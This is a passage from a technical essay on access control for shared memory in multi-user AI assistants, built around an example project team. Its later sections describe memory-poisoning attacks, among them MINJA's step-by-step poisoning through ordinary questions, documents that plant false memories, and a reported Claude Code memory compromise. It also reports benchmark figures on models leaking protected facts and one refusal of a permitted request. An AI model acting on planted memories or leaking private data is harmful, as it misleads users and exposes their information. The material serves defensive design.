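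That possibility matters because of how fragments enter shared memory. In all three experiments, GPT-4o followed a general instruction to redact, anonymise or paraphrase each fragment before the system stored it, and the system later returned eligible fragments word for word. If the model left Alice's budget in a shared fragment, the text would count as properly shared under the two graphs from then on. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may occasionally breach policy, that their users were simulated and that their settings were moderate in size. None of the experiments included an attacker, so nobody asked, as Carol did, for something they were not supposed to have.

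## Who may read a memory

Alice, Bob and Carol are on a video call, and Alice is sharing her screen, which shows the project assistant. She asks the assistant when installation will start. Alice is allowed to read every record that the answer could draw on, including her private note of what she expects to pay, but Carol can see the screen too. If the harness checks only Alice's permissions, Carol could learn Alice's budget just before bidding.

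A read rule therefore has to take account of everyone who will see the result. The read scope of a turn is the set of records that may enter the model's context, given those viewers. If $V$ is the set of viewers and $\mathrm{readers}(m)$ is the set of people whom the access control list allows to read record $m$, then

$$\mathrm{Scope}(V) = \{\, m : V \subseteq \mathrm{readers}(m) \,\}$$

A record is in scope only if every viewer is on its access control list. Lin and colleagues define the single-viewer case, which they call principal-scoped retrieval, as a search that may return only records whose current scope includes the person who asked, whatever the query. "Viewer" should be read broadly. If the assistant posts its answer in a chat channel, the viewers include everyone who can scroll back to it, possibly even people who join next month.

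### Before, during or after the model's work

A system can try to keep the budget from Carol by leaving the record out of the context, giving the model the record with an instruction to withhold it, or inspecting the finished answer and removing whatever Carol may not see.

Filtering the answer comes too late for some leaks, because the model may already have put the budget into a web search or a message to another component. The filter also has to recognise information, which is harder than recognising text. A search for "€40,000" won't catch the planner telling Carol that a bid in the high thirties would be competitive.

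An instruction to withhold a fact depends on the model's judgement, so a persuasive requester can get the model to disclose it. The advantage is that the model can use the fact without disclosing it. If Alice has a hospital appointment on Tuesday, a planner that has read about it can propose Wednesday for the meeting without giving a reason, while one that hasn't will propose Tuesday. Office calendars show colleagues that a slot is busy but hide the reason, and a memory store can likewise hold a separate "busy" record.

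Leaving the record out is the only one of the three approaches that does not rely on recognising a leak. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, argues that once the model has read a forbidden fact, redacting the response cannot undo the exposure. A test that scores only answers can't detect the exposure, since a model may answer acceptably with the fact in its context. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, similarly assume that the model may leak anything it receives, so their design for companies that share one agent service separates the data before assembling the context.

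### Row-level security

Databases offer a well-tested way to leave records out. Under row-level security, an administrator attaches a condition to a table and the database applies it to every query, whoever wrote the query. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a policy for the assistant's memory might be:

```sql
CREATE POLICY viewers_only ON memories FOR SELECT
USING (readers @> string_to_array(current_setting('app.viewers'), ','));
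```

Each row stores a list of readers. Before each turn, the harness sets `app.viewers` to the people who will see the result, such as "alice,carol". The operator `@>` then tests whether the row's list contains all of them. A query for everything about installation therefore returns only the rows that Alice and Carol may both read, even if the query itself doesn't check permissions.

If a bug leaves `app.viewers` blank, the database gets an empty list of viewers. Every row's list contains all the members of an empty list, so this policy would make the whole memory readable. It needs another clause that denies access when the list of viewers is empty. By default, PostgreSQL also exempts superusers and the table's owner from such policies, so the assistant has to connect under another account. The model must not run its own SQL on that connection, because it could change `app.viewers`.

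Released software has mishandled missing identities. OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the chat memory of Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, and rates it 7.5 out of 10. If developers did not override the toolkit's default conversation identifier, one user's data could reach another. Returning an error when no identifier was supplied would have been safer.

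*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) is one of the few works to compare row-level filtering in the database with the common alternative, filtering results in the application's own code. In 1,000 simulated queries, it found leakage of 0.2% with the application's filter and none with PostgreSQL's. The 0.2% depends on which bugs the designers chose to simulate in the application's filter, so it doesn't show how often real filters fail. A stronger argument for filtering in the database is that there are fewer places to make a mistake. An application may query its memory from fifty places in the code, each of which needs the filter, whereas the database policy is written in one place.

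### Why ranking and filtering must happen in the right order

Memory search ranks records by relevance and returns the top few, so filtering by permission after the search can leave out useful records that the user is allowed to read. Suppose Carol asks about the installation schedule. The harness takes the 20 most relevant records and drops the 17 that she is not allowed to read. Only three remain, although records 21 to 40 may include ten that she is allowed to read and that answer her question. Nothing has leaked, but the assistant appears to have forgotten information that is in its memory. If the filter runs first, the search returns the 20 most relevant records that Carol is allowed to read.

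Filtering after the search misses more relevant records as the store grows. Arceo and Narsing measured recall at five, the share of the relevant records that appear among the first five results. When they filtered after the search, recall fell from 1.000 in a store of 100 text chunks to 0.002 in a store of 50,000. Filtering inside the search avoided the decline. With no filter, between 98% and 100% of their probes returned another customer's data.

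A harness that can only filter afterwards can fetch more candidates to compensate. *Don't Stir the Pot!* (2026) calculates how many more with an inflation factor. For role $r$ and an index containing the records $D(\mathrm{idx})$, of which the role may read those in $D(r)$,

$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{|D(\mathrm{idx})|}{|D(\mathrm{idx}) \cap D(r)|} \right\rceil$$

The search fetches $\lambda k$ candidates to return $k$ records, then filters out those the user may not read. If Carol may read 150 of 1,000 records, $\lambda$ is 7, and she needs 35 candidates to get five. This works if her permitted records are spread evenly through the ranking, but often they won't be. A question about installation costs ranks Alice's notes on installation costs at the top, even if Carol may not read them, so filtering afterwards does worst on the topics where people restrict the most records. Building a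 separate index for each role removes the problem, but the system must duplicate every record that several roles can see. In one example in the paper, this raises storage to one and a half times the original.

*MemLeak*, an October 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues that Lin and colleagues summarise, also addresses where to put the check. It traced leaks between users to searches of a common pool that returned other people's entries. In tests with synthetic users, any of three measures could block the leak: a separate partition for each user, a filter on the owner's name, or an ownership check on the returned records. But partitions make sharing awkward, and checking after the search can leave too few results. A sensible harness filters during the search and checks the results again before they enter the context, since the second check takes little compute and catches entries that a faulty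 filter lets through.

*AIM*, which Microsoft researchers published in September 2026, filters memories inside the index. Each memory is labeled either public to all users or private to one owner. The search checks this label before ranking, so another user's private memory never becomes a candidate. But a language model assigns the labels, and it makes mistakes. On 672 synthetic interactions among 93 users, the best model, GPT-5.4, chose the right label 96.0% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 89.5% of the time. The index applies whatever label it is given, so a private memory mislabeled as public is open to every user.

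Two labels, private and public, are also too few for the project assistant. Only Alice and Bob should be able to use the installation budget. If AIM marks it private to Alice, Bob can't use it, but if AIM marks it public, Carol can use it too.

### Leaks through the order of results

Even when the filter removes every forbidden record, those records can affect the order of the rest. Many systems rank records once by shared keywords and once by similarity of meaning, then add each record's scores from the two lists, where the score is commonly 1/(60 + rank). Suppose Alice has two records, X and Y. X ranks first by keywords and second by meaning, and Y the reverse, so they tie. If one of Bob's private records then ranks between them by meaning, X drops to third in that list. X now scores 1/61 + 1/63 and Y scores 1/62 + 1/61, so Y ranks above X even after the filter removes Bob's record.

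*Entity-Collision* (2026) reports this flaw in its own search engine. The repair drops Bob's records before combining the two rankings and renumbers what is left. In tests after the repair, Alice's results had the same order and scores whether or not Bob's records were in the store. Liu leaves a weaker leak of the same kind open. Keyword search usually gives more weight to words that are rare across the whole store, so a word in a record that Carol can't read may still slightly change how her own results rank. Closing this leak would require separate word counts for each audience. Neither leak reveals a sentence, but someone who can ask thousands of questions may be able to work out whether a particular word occurs in Bob's notes.

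### Routes that bypass the search

The filter does not protect a record that can reach the context some other way. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service in which groups of agents, called fleets, share a store. About 44% of search probes from another fleet still found the record. Every request to fetch a record by its identifier succeeded, even from agents whose trust level should have barred them, because the code checked only which customer the agent belonged to. After a repair on 31 May 2026, the service refused all 36 requests from agents at the lower trust level and allowed all 36 from agents at the higher one.

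A cache is easier to overlook. Some systems save each answer and reuse it when a later question is similar enough, to avoid paying for the model again. If Alice asks what installation will cost and Carol later asks almost the same thing, the cache gives Carol the answer written for Alice. No search runs for Carol's question, so there are no search results to filter. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, recommends including the customer's identity in every cache key. For the project assistant, the key would need to include the whole set of viewers.

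### Audience-Bound Persistent Memory

All of these filters need each record to have a list of readers already. An administrator can't write a list for every sentence that an agent remembers. Liu proposes taking the list from the conversation, so a memory's audience is everyone who was present when the agent recorded it. The code reads their identities from the email, chat or text-message service, without using the model. If the code can't establish who was present, it doesn't store the memory.

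A record can have more than one authorised audience. The first, $\mathrm{Aud}(m)$, comes from the original conversation, and an authenticated person can add others by explicit grants. For a turn $C$ with viewers $V(C)$ at time $t$, the admitted memories are

$$\mathrm{Adm}(C,t) = \{\, m : \mathrm{Current}(m,t) \ \land\ \exists A \in \mathrm{AuthSets}(m,t) : V(C) \subseteq A \,\}$$

$\mathrm{AuthSets}(m,t)$ consists of the original audience and the audiences that grants have added. $\mathrm{Current}(m,t)$ requires that nobody has revoked, replaced or quarantined the record or anything it came from. If the system can't identify a viewer, it treats the viewers as everyone in the world, so only public records qualify. A blank viewer list therefore blocks access to all non-public records, whereas the naive database policy would have allowed it. A summary gets its audience from its sources.

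Liu's agent has a single owner, who belongs to every audience. The project assistant serves several people equally, so the table below leaves the owner out.

| Record | Audience | Alice alone | Alice and Bob | All three | Carol alone | Alice and an unidentified caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Site is closed on public holidays" | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Installation starts 3 June" | Alice, Bob, Carol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
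| "Installation budget is €40,000" | Alice, Bob | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Ask for a bigger team in July" | Alice | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Adding a viewer can only reduce the set of records the assistant may use. On the shared screen, the assistant can tell Alice the start date, but it can't use Alice's notes until Carol leaves the call.

A memory may be read only if all the viewers belong to one authorised audience, and the system never merges two audiences. Suppose Alice grants her July note to herself and Bob, and separately to herself and Carol. Bob and Carol may each see it in a conversation with Alice, but not when all three are together, because neither audience includes all three. This may be stricter than Alice intended, but she may have had reasons for telling them separately, and she can still add a grant for all three.

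A rule based on presence lets whoever heard a conversation read the memory of it, even if they heard it by accident, and this is only a rough guide to who should have access. If Dan joins the team on Monday, he was present for none of its history, so somebody has to grant him the old records one at a time. A role-based list would have given him the team notes at once. If Bob tells the assistant Carol's new phone number while she is absent, she can't read the record of her own number. And if Carol stayed on a call five minutes longer than anyone noticed, she can read whatever Alice said in those minutes until somebody removes her access.

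### The test on 10,000 histories

Liu generated 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people and compared two implementations of the rule with four other ways of searching the same memories. Each history came with questions whose answers lay in a particular record, and up to eight similar facts about other people as distractors.

The two implementations assembled 200,000 contexts in total, and none contained a forbidden item. Unscoped retrieval, which ranks by relevance and ignores who is present, put 220,385 forbidden items into its 100,000 contexts, and 82% of those contexts contained at least one. The implementations' result is not very surprising, because Liu proves that the rule excludes forbidden items if the code identifies people correctly and checks every route. The run tested whether the code followed the rule. Three simpler designs with strict boundaries also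 exposed no forbidden items in 180,000 contexts.

The results for recall say more. The figures are for five retrieved records with eight distractors present.

| Method | Recall at five |
|---|---|
| Unscoped retrieval | 0.674 |
| Separate memory for each session | 0.740 |
| Rank the top 20, then filter | 0.972 |
| Audience rule, either implementation | 0.972 |

In this test, recall of permitted evidence was 0.30 higher with the audience rule than with unscoped retrieval, because forbidden records no longer took up any of the five places in the results. On one type of question, unscoped recall fell from 0.974 with no distractors to 0.616 with eight, while recall with the rule stayed at 0.974.

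The tie with filtering afterwards can be reconciled with Arceo and Narsing's findings because the tests differed in scale. Eight distractors could not fill a window of 20, so the permitted records always fit. With 17 forbidden records, as in Carol's search, the two methods would not have tied.

Liu also specified a joint hypothesis in advance, which the study did not establish. One part predicted fewer answers in which the model gives one person's fact as another's, such as quoting Alice's rate when Carol asks for hers. This happened 7 times in 9,984 judged answers under unscoped retrieval and never under the rule. The difference was about 0.0007, but the statistical test required at least 0.0017 at this sample size, so the rule could not have passed even with no such errors. Liu reports the result as underpowered. The study also used a single generator with fixed templates to create the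 histories and only one keyword ranker, and AI judges graded the answers that did not match exactly.

All of this depends on knowing who is present. In a smaller experiment, Liu introduced seven kinds of identity fault, including forged, missing and out-of-date evidence. Admitting people in doubtful cases exposed forbidden items in 11 of 13 opportunities. Showing only public records exposed none, but withheld 15 of 43 items that the viewers were entitled to see. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) reports that its visibility rule allowed no exposures in 450 trials with all memories private. It also describes how an attacker might cause an identity fault. If an agent registers itself as a user's latest session before the real session does, the rule could protect the wrong person's records.

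### GateMem

Liu's experiment measured what went into the context, and every record had a correct audience. *GateMem*, a benchmark from June 2026, measures what the assistant replies when permissions are as untidy as they are in a workplace. Its 91 episodes come from medical, office, education and household settings and average 223 turns among 13 people. In ordinary language, these people state facts, correct them, change who may know what, and ask the assistant to forget things. At 2,218 hidden checkpoints, a person whose identity the system can trust asks a question.

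There are three measures. Utility, $U$, is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers completely. The violation rate, $A$, is the share of improper requests to which it either leaks protected information or fails to refuse or redact. The forgetting failure rate, $F$, is the share of questions about deleted information where the assistant reveals or confirms the deleted information, or does not reply that it has no such memory. The overall score is their product:

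$$\mathrm{MGS} = U \cdot (1-A) \cdot (1-F)$$

An assistant scores zero if it refuses every request or tells everyone everything. With the full history in its context, GPT-5.4 scored $0.914 \times 0.896 \times 0.977 = 0.80$ in the medical setting, the highest score in any setting.

The benchmark compared seven memory designs on six models: GPT-4o-mini (2024), Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (all 2025), and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (both 2026). The table gives the overall percentage score for six of the designs, averaged over the four settings. A-MEM, Mem0 and REMem are dedicated memory systems that organise what they store into linked notes, extracted facts and a graph of events, respectively.

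| Memory design | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Llama-4-Maverick | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 65 | 70 | 47 | 56 | 30 | 27 |
| Plain search | 37 | 41 | 23 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| Search with access rules | 34 | 34 | 24 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| A-MEM | 37 | 38 | 23 | 29 | 11 | 11 |
| Mem0 | 24 | 22 | 15 | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| REMem, iterative version | 27 | 33 | 19 | 24 | 6 | 11 |

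Putting the full history in the context scored highest with every model, but the separate measures suggest that this is not a strong argument against leaving records out. In the education setting, GPT-5.4 answered 85.6% of legitimate questions with the full history and 32.8% with plain search, while the violation rate was 12.8% with both. The full history did better there because the search kept missing the evidence. It was also easy to include, since an average episode is only about 5,200 tokens. A company's memory over several years would be far larger.

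The full-history results are also the best evidence of how well models follow instructions to withhold what they have read. GPT-5.4 had the policy and the requester's identity but still violated it on 10% to 34% of improper requests, depending on the setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's range was 8% to 19%. Newer models may well do better, but an access control list that failed 10% of the time would not pass an audit.

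Adding access rules to the search reduced both leaks and useful answers. In the medical setting with GPT-5.4, violations fell from 25.0% to 10.9%, while utility fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. In one case, the system refused a pharmacist's request for a patient's current medication card, which pharmacists in that episode were allowed to see. The tradeoff was better in the office setting, where GPT-5.4's violations were 19.9% with access rules and 33.9% with the full history, and the overall scores were almost equal.

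Most of the medical violations that the benchmark examined in detail, with GPT-4o-mini, came from nearly legitimate requests, made either by a clinician not assigned to the patient or through a question that approached the protected fact indirectly. Liu's rule doesn't cover a permitted person who asks for slightly too much. Liu tried to apply the audience rule to all 2,218 checkpoints but could use none, because GateMem doesn't label its records with audiences. GateMem's search with access rules isn't a strict gate either, since it works partly by restating the policy to the model. So nobody has yet measured how a strict read filter would score on these episodes.

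### Hard cases for a list of readers

In one of GateMem's medical examples, a relative is allowed to know when a patient's appointments are, but not the test results, the medication or the doctors' assessment. If the store holds the sentence "Rosa is back on Thursday at nine to discuss the biopsy", a single access list must either hide the appointment from a relative who could drive Rosa there or reveal the biopsy. Storing the time and the reason separately works if someone anticipates the need to do so. It works less well when the appointment is at the oncology clinic, because the location suggests the reason.

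Facts that people can infer from permitted ones are harder to protect. Suppose Carol may read one note that gives the whole project's budget as €100,000 and another that gives the cost of everything except installation as €60,000. No record she may read states the installation budget, but she can calculate it by subtraction. A checker could test pairs of records as well as single ones, but 1,000 records make 499,500 pairs, and some inferences need three records or a fact from outside the store.

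*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests for this with 288 synthetic cases in which a sensitive relation appears in no single session but can be pieced together from several. An agent may then state the relation while doing an ordinary task that didn't call for it. The study covers six memory systems and concludes that how the stored facts connect matters more than which facts are visible, and a list of readers cannot express a connection. Wang and Zhang (2026) give some idea of how common such connections are in *MemLeak*, which is unrelated to the study by Mudgal and colleagues despite the title. They deleted half the facts from synthetic profiles of only 20 facts each, and found that 18.3% of the deleted facts were recoverable from other text about the same person. Images leaked 12.0% of the deleted facts. Removing related images cut that to 2.0%, but also removed 21%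 of the images they had meant to keep. Widening the filter to cover inferences therefore works to some extent, but it also removes a good deal of harmless material.

An emergency presents the opposite problem, because the list is too narrow. Suppose a lorry arrives at the site on a Saturday, the gate code is in Alice's private notes, and Alice is on a plane. Bob asks the assistant for the code, and it refuses. If the model could grant access whenever it judged a situation urgent, Carol could simply claim urgency. GateMem includes this kind of pressure among its attacks. Many hospitals have a "break-glass" override that lets a doctor open a record they would not normally see. The system logs the access, and someone reviews it afterwards. In the project assistant, the administrator could give Bob access to that one record for an hour. This would take a few minutes and require somebody to be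 on duty.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that whether information is private depends on the setting. Under her theory of contextual integrity, whether it is right to pass information on depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the terms on which people shared it. For example, a doctor may properly share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor, but giving it to the patient's employer would be a betrayal.

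An access control list specifies only who may read which record. For example, Bob may read that Alice is on leave in June because he has to plan around it. If he later asks the assistant to help him argue that he should take over her project, and the draft cites her leave, he has seen nothing that the list forbids, but Alice would have good reason to object. Liu accepts this limitation and says that the audience rule covers only the recipient part of contextual integrity.

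People also disagree about the norms. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) plants private facts in the files of simulated users to test whether the facts leak, and bases its privacy labels on individual answers to a 2014 Pew Research Center survey. The same category of fact can be private for one user and not for another, so an administrator's single rule for "health information" or "finances" will be wrong for some users. Gupta and colleagues (2026) present *PiSAs*, a benchmark of contextual integrity in systems with several users, and conclude that such systems need protections beyond those they studied.

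Defenders of lists reasonably reply that a list can be useful without capturing the norms. It can set a limit, and a model or a more detailed policy can apply the norms within it. If the planner misjudges the tone of Bob's draft, Bob sees a fact used indiscreetly, but it is one he was already allowed to know. Carol still can't get the budget, however cleverly she describes her purpose, because the model or policy can only narrow what the list allows. EP-Mem, a design described by Lin and colleagues, adds norms in this way by applying each user's disclosure preferences at storage, retrieval and generation, with exceptions for particular audiences.

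This answers the objection that lists allow too much, but it doesn't help when the norms would allow more than the list does, as with Bob and the gate code. The second layer can also make an agent withhold information it may share. Lin and colleagues report that in HEAMS, a November 2026 evaluation of memory systems, a policy on what an agent should recall reduced leaks but also led the agent to pass on less of what it was permitted to share.

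## Who may write a memory

Write rules limit who can influence what the assistant does later, whereas read rules only limit what people can learn from memory. Suppose that in March the web reader checks a page for Bob and saves a line stating that the supplier has changed its bank account. In April, Alice asks the planner to pay the supplier's invoice. A memory search returns the saved line, and the planner sends the money to the new account. If the line was false, whoever wrote the page has redirected Alice's payment without having access to the assistant.

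Whoever may write a memory can influence future decisions. A mistaken write can affect every run that retrieves the record until somebody finds and removes it.

### Six kinds of write

In many permission systems, a single "write" operation covers several powers. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats adding, updating and deleting as separate actions that an agent chooses among. The project assistant needs a finer division because its stores also differ in who reads them and how much the planner trusts them.

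| Operation | Example | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Create a record | Save a new page from the supplier's site | Web reader, in saved web results only |
| Append to a record | Add a line to the audit log | Planner |
| Edit a record | Correct a delivery date in the team notes | Alice and Bob |
| Delete a record | Remove an obsolete team note | Administrator |
| Promote a record | Copy a lesson from Alice's notes to the team notes | Alice, with the administrator's approval |
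| Change a label | Mark a saved web result as verified | Administrator |

Creating and appending are the least dangerous ways to write to memory because they leave the existing text intact. They can still do harm, since a search returns only a few records and new ones can displace old ones.

An edited record keeps the trust earned by the original version. If Bob has checked "First delivery due 14 May" against the contract and the summariser later changes the date, the new date still looks as if Bob checked it. Deletion can mislead without adding any false text. If Carol could delete the team note "Carol's quote excludes insurance", her quote would look cheaper, and a filter that searches for hostile text would find nothing.

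Promoting a record to the team notes changes who reads it but not its wording. Alice should have a say in the promotion because the note is hers, and so should whoever looks after the team notes, because the record will also influence Bob's and Carol's runs. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) argue that access control doesn't settle which candidate memories should become shared. Their design keeps an agent's memory private by default and promotes a record only if other agents have a use for it.

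Anyone who can raise a record's trust label can get around the other rules. If the planner acts only on verified records, for example, anyone who can mark a record as verified can make the planner act on it. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory design that attaches an authority level to each record, lets only the owner raise that level. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent principals to raise a label, such as people who authenticate over separate channels, so that one attacker with many accounts can't supply both approvals. Lowering a label is safer, so Bob could reasonably be allowed to mark any team note as doubtful.

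### The writer and the source

A list of permitted writers is not enough. For example, every night the summariser reads the day's saved web results and writes a digest into the team notes. The harness allows the write because the summariser is on the list for those notes. But the digest's content came from strangers' web pages, and nobody gave those strangers permission to write team notes.

The harness therefore has to check the writer and the source separately. Let $W(o)$ be the components that may write to store $o$, $S(o)$ the sources whose content the store may hold, and $\mathrm{src}(m)$ the sources of a new record $m$. Component $c$ may write $m$ to $o$ only if

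$$c \in W(o) \ \land\ \mathrm{src}(m) \subseteq S(o)$$

If $S$ for the team notes covers Alice, Bob and the contracts folder but no web pages, the digest fails the second condition even though the summariser passes the first. The harness must record the sources itself, because a model's account of its sources is also generated text and may be wrong.

Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls mixing untrusted data with trusted data "trust laundering" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. He says the mixture is very hard to trace because it looks like normal reasoning.

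A write can also pass both checks and still be wrong. If Alice says that Carol's rate might go up in June and the summariser records that it will, the writer and the source are both legitimate, but the memory overstates what Alice said. Lin and colleagues describe overstated notes of this kind.

### Biba's integrity model

Kenneth Biba worked out rules for this problem in 1977. Most earlier work on mandatory access rules had aimed to keep secrets from leaking, whereas Biba wanted to keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. His model gives each subject $s$ (a person or program) and each object $o$ an integrity level, written $i(s)$ and $i(o)$. As Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, recounts, Biba proposed three policies, of which only strict integrity had much lasting influence. It has two rules:

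$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } i(s) \le i(o)$$

$$s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } i(o) \le i(s)$$

A subject may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. Suppose the administrator and the standing instructions have level 3, the planner and the team notes level 2, and the web reader and the saved web results level 1. The web reader may read the standing instructions but can't write to them, because their level is higher than its own. Text on a web page therefore can't change company policy through the web reader, however persuasive it is.

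The read rule gives the planner little reason to search the web. The planner is at level 2, so it can't read the web results saved at level 1 and can't tell Bob the delivery date listed on the supplier's site.

Biba's low-water-mark policy allows the read but lowers the reader. After $s$ reads $o$, its level becomes

$$i(s) := \min(i(s), i(o))$$

The planner can now read the saved page and answer Bob, but it drops to level 1 and can no longer write to the team notes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to actions, so a model that has read untrusted data may not authorise an action that requires high integrity.

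The drawback is that levels only go down. If a planner run lasts all day and the planner reads a web page at nine o'clock, it cannot write to the team notes until evening. The harness can partly fix this by starting each task in a fresh context, with the planner back at level 2, as long as no low-level records go into that context. This works because a model's only knowledge of the task is in its context.

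Lecture slides from Purdue University also describe a version that lowers the object's level. The web reader may edit the standing instructions, but the edit drops them to level 1, and the harness can then stop presenting them as orders. This prevents a stranger's sentence from gaining authority, but anyone who can steer the web reader can remove company policy's authority with a single edit. An outright ban on the write is better for the standing instructions.

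Biba's third option, the ring policy, lets subjects read anything without lowering their integrity level. According to the Purdue slides, the policy relies on subjects to process their inputs correctly. That may be reasonable for a small, well-tested program, but prompt injection works because language models don't reliably process their inputs correctly.

None of these policies checks whether a record is true. Bob, at level 2, can enter the wrong delivery date in the team notes, while a level-1 web page may have the right one.

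### Anthropic's and Letta's stores

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, has memory stores in beta. As Anthropic's *Using agent memory* described them in November 2026, each store appears to the agent as a directory of text files. When creating a session, the developer sets each store to `read_write` (the default) or `read_only`. The file system enforces this setting, so a model that follows an injected instruction still can't write to a read-only store. A session can have up to eight stores, but nobody can add or remove one while the session is running.

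The project assistant could attach its standing instructions as read-only and the saved web results as read-write. Anthropic's announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a similar arrangement, with a read-only store for the whole organisation and a writable one for each user. A planner and a web reader in the same session would have the same permissions, so the company would have to run them in separate sessions to give them different permissions.

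The setting doesn't separate creating from editing or deleting. Version history makes up for some of this. Every change creates a version that nobody can edit and that remains after the memory is deleted. A developer can undo a bad write by fetching an earlier version and writing it back. But Anthropic may delete versions after 30 days, except for recent versions of memories that still exist. If a poisoned memory causes harm in March and someone deletes it that month, its history may be gone by May unless the company has exported it.

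Each version records the session that wrote it, but not the web page the text came from. Anthropic recommends limiting write access to the sessions that need it, saying this makes a store's growth easier to track. Hostile input is a stronger reason, since a developer who keeps the default lets every browsing session alter memory.

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, gives each agent its own store and lets an organisation add shared ones. Letta's *Shared memory* describes each shared store as a repository in Git, the version-control system programmers use for code. An attached agent edits the files, commits its changes and pushes them, and other agents then pull them into their own copies. Letta describes only attachments that allow editing, so an organisation's only choice is whether to attach an agent. Git's history helps people find and reverse a bad change, but other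 agents may already have pulled it and acted on it.

### What an attacker needs

A poisoned record affects a later decision only if the system stores it, a search retrieves it, and the model acts on it. Published attack success rates often cover only one or two of these steps.

In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent retrieved a poisoned record and how often it then gave the attacker's answer. Their attacker sends the agent one message and can't read or edit its memory, but needs the model's weights to compute text that will steer it. In a memory system called MemoryOS, searches retrieved the poisoned record for 46.5% of later questions on the chosen topic. When the record was retrieved, the agent gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time. Both steps therefore succeeded for 35.6% of the questions ($0.465 \times 0.766$), compared with 18.1% in a second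 memory system, MemGPT. Retrieval fell from 61.4% for the first question on a topic to 35.4% over the first fifty. Three simpler attacks failed completely. The main tests used a model with only 7 billion parameters.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose memory all users share. The attacker asks plausible questions that include a false reason to substitute one thing for another, such as one patient's records for another's. The agent follows the reasoning and stores it as an example of how to answer. The attacker then repeats the process with shorter and shorter explanations, until the stored question looks like an ordinary user's. When a victim asks something similar, the agent retrieves these examples and makes the same substitution.

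Across agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attack questions produced a poisoned record, and the agents then handled 76.8% of the victims' questions incorrectly. In the project assistant, too, a user can write to memory by asking a question. If the harness saves every conversation as an example for everyone, Carol writes to shared memory each time she asks something, even if she has no write permission on the team notes.

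Later work casts doubt on how well MINJA would work in practice. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested it on a medical agent using GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but under 7% when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. Retrieving ten records instead of three raised this to 38%. The experiment covered only one pair of patients, so the exact figures mean little, but the explanation that correct records on the same subject crowd out false ones is convincing. Dong and colleagues similarly found that success on one medical dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as harmless questions increased from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on another medical dataset and a shopping task.

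*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who never contacts the assistant. The attacker plants text in a document or web page so that when a user asks the assistant about it, the assistant saves a false memory about that user. The experiment paired documents with 700 false memories, some meant to change how the assistant talks and others to change what it does with its tools. When the models saved their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories aimed at conversation and 91.5% of those aimed at tool use, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%.

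Having a separate memory manager save memories lowered the conversational figures to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The manager now writes the memory, but the content still comes from the attacker's document. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may resist better.

For Pulipaka and colleagues, the table gives the range of rates across six models that save their own memories. The later effects in that study are for questions related to the false memory. On unrelated questions, overall success was at most 5%.

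| Study | Access needed | Stored | Effect once retrieved | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Ordinary questions, shared memory | 98.2% | Not separated | 76.8% |
| Tian and colleagues, MemoryOS | One message and the model's weights | Logged automatically | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, conversation | A document the user opens | 64.2–99.8% | 42–85% | 41.0–73.9% |
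| Pulipaka and colleagues, actions | A document the user opens | 6.5–97.0% | 60–89% | 3.0–66.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show why the columns need to stay separate. It acted on 60% of the related false memories about actions when they were in its context, but it had stored so few of them that the overall rate was about 3%.

Attacks of this kind have also worked on released products. Cisco found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and named it MemoryTrap. Habler told Help Net Security that one poisoned memory object could spread across sessions, users and subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. The attack also reached other places from which the agent takes trusted instructions. Cisco has disclosed the method, and a fix is in place. The case has no success rate to compare with the others.

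### Why separate channels are not enough

A natural response is to keep company rules and user preferences in separate stores and tell the model that the rules take priority. In *From Storage to Steering* (March 2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested this against what they call memory control flow attacks, in which a stored preference changes which tools an agent uses or in what order.

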